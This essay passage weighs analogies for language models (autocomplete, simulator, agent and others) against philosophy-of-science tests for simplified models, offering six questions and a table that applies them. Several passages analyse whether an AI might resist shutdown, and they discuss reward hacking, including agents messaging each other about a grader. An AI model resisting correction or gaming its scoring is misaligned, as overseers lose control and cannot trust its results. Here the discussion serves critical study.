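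The closest test of Salvaggio's point for AI is *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), by Ziv Epstein and colleagues. They described the same picture-making system to some people as a tool and to others as an agent. People who read about an agent gave more responsibility to the AI and less to the artist who used it. This supports the idea that describing software as an agent can shift responsibility away from a person. But the study was about a picture in an auction, and its result may not apply to a break-in, where readers also hear about the company and its victims.

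Describing AI in human terms doesn't always affect how much people trust it. For *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Nanna Inie and colleagues, including Emily Bender, gave 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, some in human terms and others in plain technical ones. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human terms, and the type of product seemed to matter more than the wording.

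In *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues asked over 12,000 Americans for a metaphor for AI. The metaphors, together with how human, warm and competent they made AI seem, accounted for about 21 per cent of the variation in trust in AI and 18 per cent of the variation in willingness to use it. Since people chose the metaphors themselves, the study can't show whether a metaphor makes people trust AI or people who already trust AI pick friendlier ones.

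Bode calls the talk of doomsday a "misdirection" from more ordinary harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether it distracts readers in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), with three experiments on 10,800 people. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. The experiments measured individuals' worries after a few headlines, so Bode could still be right that months of such coverage take up the time of journalists and legislators.

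None of these experiments tested how any of the five toy models affects people's views on how governments should regulate AI. They make it plausible that calling a model "autocomplete" or "an agent" shifts some opinions, particularly about who is responsible. We don't know how large the shift would be for someone who has also read the facts of a case like Hugging Face.

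## Tests for when a toy model can be trusted

A toy model can persuade readers and still be a poor basis for reasoning. Scientists know this problem well, because much of their work starts from descriptions they know are false, such as a solar system with only one planet. Philosophers of science have worked out conditions that such descriptions should meet, and most of these conditions apply just as well to toy models of language models.

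### What scientists require of a simplified description

In 1785, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun and turn on an axis, and some have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses his argument to explain the philosopher Mary Hesse's 1960s method for laying out analogies, which uses terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The features that both sides share are the positive analogy, and the known differences are the negative analogy. Features of the familiar side that may or may not exist on the other side are the neutral analogy. In Reid's argument, orbiting the Sun is part of the positive analogy, and having inhabitants is part of the neutral analogy.

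Hesse thought the shared features must also be causally connected to the feature we infer. Mars's moons are evidence of life there only if having a moon helps life develop. She also rejected any analogy whose essential features were missing from the target. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by picturing heat as a fluid. But a fluid doesn't disappear, and a steam engine turns some of its heat into motion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that which features are essential depends on the conclusion being drawn. The fluid picture is wrong about engines, but it correctly predicts how heat spreads along a metal bar, where no heat turns into anything else.

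Similarities between a toy model and a language model should be judged by whether they support the conclusion, not by how many there are. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps they also live on Mars. Today's Mars resembles Antarctica more than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but the argument is stronger for ancient Mars because cold makes life harder. Likewise, a language model can resemble a phone keyboard in a dozen ways that have nothing to do with planning, and those similarities are no evidence that it can't plan.

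The philosopher Paul Bartha sets two conditions for an analogy. In the familiar case, there must be a clear connection between the features the two cases share and the one we infer, and there must be some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so we might infer by analogy that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area.

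The answer depends on why the result holds for rectangles. If the sides are a and b, the perimeter fixes a + b, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. For a box with sides x, y and z, the surface area fixes the sum xy + yz + zx. The product of these three face areas is x²y²z², the square of the volume. Three numbers with a fixed sum also have the largest product when they are equal, so the cube has the largest volume.

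Other facts about flat shapes don't carry over to solid ones. You can cut a square with straight cuts and rearrange the pieces into a triangle of the same area. In 1900, the mathematician Max Dehn proved that this is impossible for a cube and a regular triangular pyramid of the same volume. The comparison between flat and solid shapes is therefore reliable for some conclusions but not others, and we can tell which only by checking the link.

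The ecologist Richard Levins worried that a model's results may come from its simplifications and not from nature, since no model can include every influence on a wild population. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), he recommended modelling the same problem several times with different simplifications and trusting the results that all the models share.

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, illustrates this with a standard model of predators and prey:

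dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

V is the number of prey and P the number of predators. The prey grow at rate r, the predators die at rate m, a is the rate at which predators catch prey, and b is how well they turn their catch into offspring. Over time, the prey average m/(ab) and the predators r/a. With r = 1, m = 0.5, a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, that is 500 aphids and 100 ladybirds. If a farmer sprays a pesticide that harms both, so that r falls to 0.8 and m rises to 0.7, the averages become 700 aphids and 80 ladybirds, and the farmer has more pests than before. Ecologists call this the Volterra principle.

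The same equations predict that both populations will rise and fall for ever. If we add a limit on how many aphids the field can feed, the cycles vanish, but the pesticide still helps the aphids. With a limit of 2,000 aphids, the pesticide takes the field from 500 aphids and 75 ladybirds to 700 and 52. Weisberg reports that the principle also holds when there is a limit on how much the predators can eat. Nobody could have told from the simplest model alone that its prediction about pesticides was reliable and its prediction about cycles was not.

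The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected that agreement among models proves nothing if all of them are false. Weisberg answers that a robust result is conditional. If the real system has the structure the models share and nothing interferes, the result follows, but somebody still has to show that the system has that structure. Harris points out in *The epistemic value of independent lies* that philosophers still disagree about whether agreement among models confirms anything.

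A model can also be good for one purpose and bad for another. The philosopher Wendy Parker has long favoured judging models by their fitness for a purpose. Her *Model Evaluation* (2024) lists this among several ways to judge a model, along with how accurately it represents its target. Climate scientists judged by purpose when some models in an international comparison called CMIP6 simulated implausibly fast warming. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) reports that they excluded some models or gave them less weight when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

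Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, examine very simple scientific models, some of which are based on a well-tested theory. A model of the Sun with a single planet leaves out all the other planets, but astronomers can use Newton's laws to add them and calculate how much difference they make. Such a model can therefore explain how the planet actually moves.

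Other toy models have no such theory. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined people of two colours scattered at random on a grid, who move only if fewer than about 30 per cent of their neighbours share their colour. After a few rounds, the grid splits into separate neighbourhoods. This refutes the claim that segregation always requires strong prejudice. The model doesn't explain why Chicago is segregated, because it leaves out income, education and much else, and we have no theory of how to put them back. Reutlinger and colleagues conclude that Schelling's model shows how segregation could arise.

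Autocomplete, the lookup database, the compressed internet, the simulator and the agent are all more like Schelling's grid than like the Sun and its planet. Some of them have a related theorem, such as the link between prediction and file size, but we have no established theory for estimating how far a real language model will depart from the toy model. By themselves, they show at most how a language model might behave.

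### Six questions to ask

These ideas suggest six questions to ask about any argument that draws a conclusion about safety from a toy model. Nobody has measured whether people who use these questions judge such arguments better.

1. Do the premise and the conclusion concern the same thing, whether that is the training objective, the internal mechanism, the form of the output or the behaviour of the deployed system?
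2. Do we know that the target has the feature that does the work?
3. Does the conclusion survive when we relax the weakest assumption?
4. Would the toy model have led people to predict results that we now know?
5. Have the people who use it said what would make them give it up?
6. If the conclusion is wrong, which way does the error push, and what would it cost?

An argument that moves from the training objective to the deployed system needs separate evidence for that move. The Association for Psychological Science warns authors that language models "can generate content that is linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin thinks this wording implies that the training objective determines the quality of a finished system's output. He cites PaperQA2, an agent that finds and reads full papers. On questions about the scientific literature, its precision was 85.2 per cent, compared with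 73.8 per cent for doctoral-level experts with internet access and up to a week.

Often nobody knows whether the target has the crucial feature. Parker names limited observations and opaque models among the main obstacles to judging models in any science. Researchers who study language models have one advantage over ecologists, because they can alter a network's internal activity and watch what changes, as they did with Othello and with rhyming couplets. Until they have looked for the feature, it stays in Hesse's neutral analogy, and they have good reason to look for it but not to assume that it is present or absent.

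*The Robust Volterra Principle* (Weisberg and Reisman, 2008) distinguishes between testing a conclusion by changing the model's numbers, its structure and the way it represents the system. The conclusion LeCun draws from his formula for compounding errors still holds if we change only the numbers, since any constant error rate above zero makes the chance of success decline exponentially as tasks get longer. It no longer holds for long tasks if we change the structure by letting the language model recover from mistakes.

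Agreement among toy models adds support for a conclusion only if the models are, in Levins's word, "independent". Autocomplete, the lookup database and the compressed internet all suggest that a language model can't go far beyond its training text, but all three rest on the assumption that the model has nothing to work with except what it took from that text. Their agreement is therefore no stronger evidence than any one of them alone. The shared assumption fails once developers train on reward and let the model check its own work.

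Known results help most when different toy models would have led to different forecasts. Suppose the agent picture gives an 80 per cent probability that a model will cheat on a badly scored test, and the autocomplete picture gives 20 per cent. If the model cheats, the odds in favour of the agent picture rise fourfold. If the two pictures had given 80 and 75 per cent, the odds would hardly change. WillPetillo and colleagues recommend judging whether to believe a theory's "big" predictions by looking for "small" ones, which matter little in themselves but are easy to check. They list three big predictions of simulator theory, including that misuse may be a larger problem than people had imagined, but for its small predictions they say only that more research is needed.

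A toy model is harder to rescue after it fails if its user has said in advance what would refute it. WillPetillo and colleagues compare bad rescues to the epicycles of ancient astronomy, the extra circles that kept the Earth at the centre of the planets' paths. A bad rescue explains the awkward result after the fact and narrows what the theory covers, while a good one makes new predictions and explains why the old theory worked where it did, as Einstein's physics does for Newton's. Limiting the "compressed internet" model to base models narrows it in this way, but is still honest if the user also stops drawing conclusions about commercial systems from it.

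Few people say in advance what a toy model is for or when they would drop it. A business writer does both in Commoncog's *A Vaccine for Anthropomorphism of AI*. He wanted to stop his father from treating chatbots "like, well, god", so he described words as stars in the sky and a language model as a very sophisticated autocomplete that moves arrows between them. He calls this explanation "useful but not accurate", doesn't use it to forecast what AI will become, and asks readers to say so if it stops being useful.

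Such limits tend to get lost when a picture spreads, as happened with "stochastic parrot". *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (Wallis, 2026) describes a related difficulty in research on microbes, where people often use data that others produced. Judging the data by their fitness for purpose can then work poorly.

The cost of an error doesn't make a conclusion any truer, but it affects how much evidence we should demand before acting. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, argue that judging scientific work by its purpose leaves room for values of this kind. Suppose a safeguard costs C and would prevent a harm that costs L and has a probability of p. It is worth having if

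p × L > C

If a safeguard costs $1 million and the harm it prevents would cost $1 billion, the safeguard pays for itself when the probability of the harm is above 0.1 per cent. A company that wants to drop the safeguard must therefore show that the harm is less likely than that, and calling the model autocomplete doesn't show this. If the safeguard costs $500 million, the threshold is 50 per cent, and comparing the model to a hostile alien species isn't enough to justify the safeguard.

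### The questions applied

The table applies the six questions to one argument from each toy model and to the error formula.

| Argument | Same thing? | Feature in the target? | Survives? | Fits known results? | Users said what would refute it? | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete: it only predicts words, so it can't scheme | No, moves from objective to behaviour | No | No | No | Rarely | False reassurance, high cost |
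| Lookup database: without documents on an obscure subject, the model won't know the subject | Yes, both concern what the weights hold | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Yes, by running the experiment | False reassurance, lower cost if other safeguards stay |
| Compressed internet: a copy can't exceed its original, so there is no superhuman ability | No, moves from base model to deployed system | No | No | No, in mathematics | Chiang did, for a different conclusion | False reassurance, high cost |
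| Simulator: only characters have goals, so it is enough to check the Assistant | No, moves from base model to deployed system | Partly | Unknown | Partly | Partly | False reassurance, high cost |
| Agent: a capable system will resist being switched off | Only if "agent" keeps one meaning | Unknown | No | Partly | Rarely | False alarm, weaker products |
| Error formula: mistakes compound, so long tasks are out of reach | Partly, moves from tokens to tasks | No | No | No | Rarely | False reassurance, high cost |

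The lookup database passes because the conclusion in the table is narrow. The two experiments on filtered training text could have refuted that conclusion. They mostly supported it, though one found a much smaller effect than the other. If we widen the conclusion from "the model won't know this" to "the product can't help with this", the argument fails for any product with a search tool.

The simulator's mixed results have different causes. Networks contain patterns that represent types of character, but nobody has ruled out that something else in the system has goals. Marks and colleagues did at least say when their version of the theory might stop working.

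The agent picture does badly in the table because its argument about shutdown assumes a lasting goal, which nobody has demonstrated, and because the conclusion no longer follows if the system has a strong enough preference for accepting correction. The same picture also supports a much better argument, that a system trained to get a high score will tend to exploit gaps in the scoring. This argument assumes only training on scores, which developers use, and not a lasting goal. People made the prediction years before it came true in language models, and a false alarm leads to little more than some extra checking. The argument would be refuted if models trained heavily on a flawed score regularly left alone gaps that would have raised their score.

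The error formula passes the test when we apply it only to permanent mistakes, such as deleting a customer's records. Its conclusion about these mistakes still holds if we assume the model can recover from other errors.

### Lin's table and Barnett's golden retriever

Lin built a table of six misconceptions about language models. For each one, he lists what it gets right, the distinction it blurs, the mistake that follows, a question to ask and a practical remedy. One misconception is that language models produce "the average of the internet" and so must be bland. Lin asks what happens when someone changes the prompt and sampling settings such as temperature. If the output gets livelier, the blandness came from product choices rather than the mathematics of training.

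Lin's questions are often more practical than the six above, because the reader can use them to decide which experiment to run. They are mainly designed to catch arguments that confuse one thing with another, such as a training objective with a finished system. But an argument can avoid most of that confusion and still be wrong. The main fault in LeCun's formula, for example, is a false assumption about recovery, which has to be checked against what models do. Lin's table also has no question about whether a picture has a record of successful forecasts, or about which kind of error would be worse.

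Lin also cites evidence that carefully written rules may change very little. About 70 per cent of the journals in one analysis had adopted policies on AI, but the amount of AI-assisted writing didn't differ detectably between journals with and without one. A set of questions about toy models could easily have as little effect on how people argue.

Matthew Barnett wrote in 2024 that people should largely stop relying on analogies when they discuss the risks of AI. He complained that people choose them for the feelings they evoke. Ajeya Cotra had compared developing AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but attack its owner as an adult. Barnett asked why a golden retriever wouldn't be just as good a comparison. He accepts that the chimpanzee shows that misaligned AI is possible, but he sees no reason in the comparison to think it likely, and he would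 rather have detailed arguments about AI itself. He is just as critical of the reassuring comparison between AI and Google Maps.

One reader replied that Barnett's own forecast, which he called a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends", also depended on an unstated picture of how AI develops. The reader has a point, since any forecast about a system that doesn't exist yet has to assume that it will resemble something. But an extrapolation at least starts from measurements of AI systems, while an analogy to chimpanzees doesn't.

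Barnett's swap is a useful check. If we can replace the chimpanzee with a retriever and get the opposite conclusion, the features that AI shares with both animals don't support either conclusion. Retrievers are safer than chimpanzees partly because people bred the friendlier dogs for many generations. Following Bartha's approach, we then need to know whether post-training changes a model's dispositions as deeply as breeding changed dogs', or changes only its outward behavior, as raising a chimpanzee at home might. Researchers can study that directly in language models, without relying on either animal analogy.

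### Objections

The six questions apply to an argument, not to the toy model as a whole, so they don't forbid simplification. No toy model does well on all six for every conclusion, but a narrow argument can pass when a broad one based on the same model fails. A toy model can also be useful without representing anything real, as *Talk about toy models* argues using the Kac ring, a very simple model from statistical physics. Similarly, the network trained on Othello moves is unlike anything companies sell, but it refuted a general claim about next-token predictors, because that took only one counterexample. Showing that a commercial system is safe, or that it will turn on its owners, requires much more evidence than one example.

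People who worry about future systems have a better objection. A warning is most useful before the danger exists, when analogy may be the only evidence. Archaeologists sometimes have to rely on analogy too. They couldn't ask the ancient Moche of Peru about the odd marks on the necks of their pots, so they looked at present-day Peruvian potters, who use such marks to tell their own work apart when they share a kiln.

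The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes analogies that make a conclusion more probable from those that only show it deserves investigation. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metal. Pointed metal attracted the laboratory kind, so he asked whether it would also attract lightning and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." Hesse's rules would have rejected his argument because he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to pointed metal, but he offered it only as a reason to do the experiment.

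Early warnings about AI can work in the same way. The people who warned about reward hacking had little more than simple programs and theory as evidence, but their warning was valuable because others could test it on each new system. Some dangers are too serious to wait and see whether they happen, and for these the rule about costs applies. A weak analogy can justify a cheap precaution, such as keeping a record of what an agent does, but an expensive one needs better evidence. Anyone can abuse the rule by imagining a catastrophe big enough to make p × L large, so the person who gives the warning should also have to defend the probability.

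Analogies also affect what people look for. In the nineteenth century, some physicists thought atoms gave out light of particular colours the way tuning forks give out notes, so they searched the colours for the patterns that vibrating objects produce. Quantum mechanics later provided a different explanation, which was the correct one. Someone who expects an AI to resist being switched off may likewise test for that and miss several hundred agents exchanging messages about a grader. It is safer to have people with different toy models design the tests.

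The hardest objection to answer is that people can apply the six questions selectively. The philosopher John Norton argues that no formal rule can separate good analogies from bad ones, because everything depends on facts about the particular case. The six questions have the same limit, because someone has to decide which assumption is weakest and how much evidence is enough, and a person who dislikes a conclusion will be tempted to ask for more evidence. Letting an opponent choose the assumption to relax would help, as would writing down the answers before the next experiment.

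It also helps to ask the same question of the opposite argument. Many sceptics want proof that a model has a lasting goal before they will worry about shutdown, but they accept without proof that a polite assistant has no such goal. Many people who fear AI do the reverse, treating every good result as a possible disguise but taking a single bad one at face value. Nobody has shown whether current models have such a goal. Anyone who holds both arguments to the same standard has to treat the question as open and, in the meantime, choose precautions based on how much harm each mistake would do.
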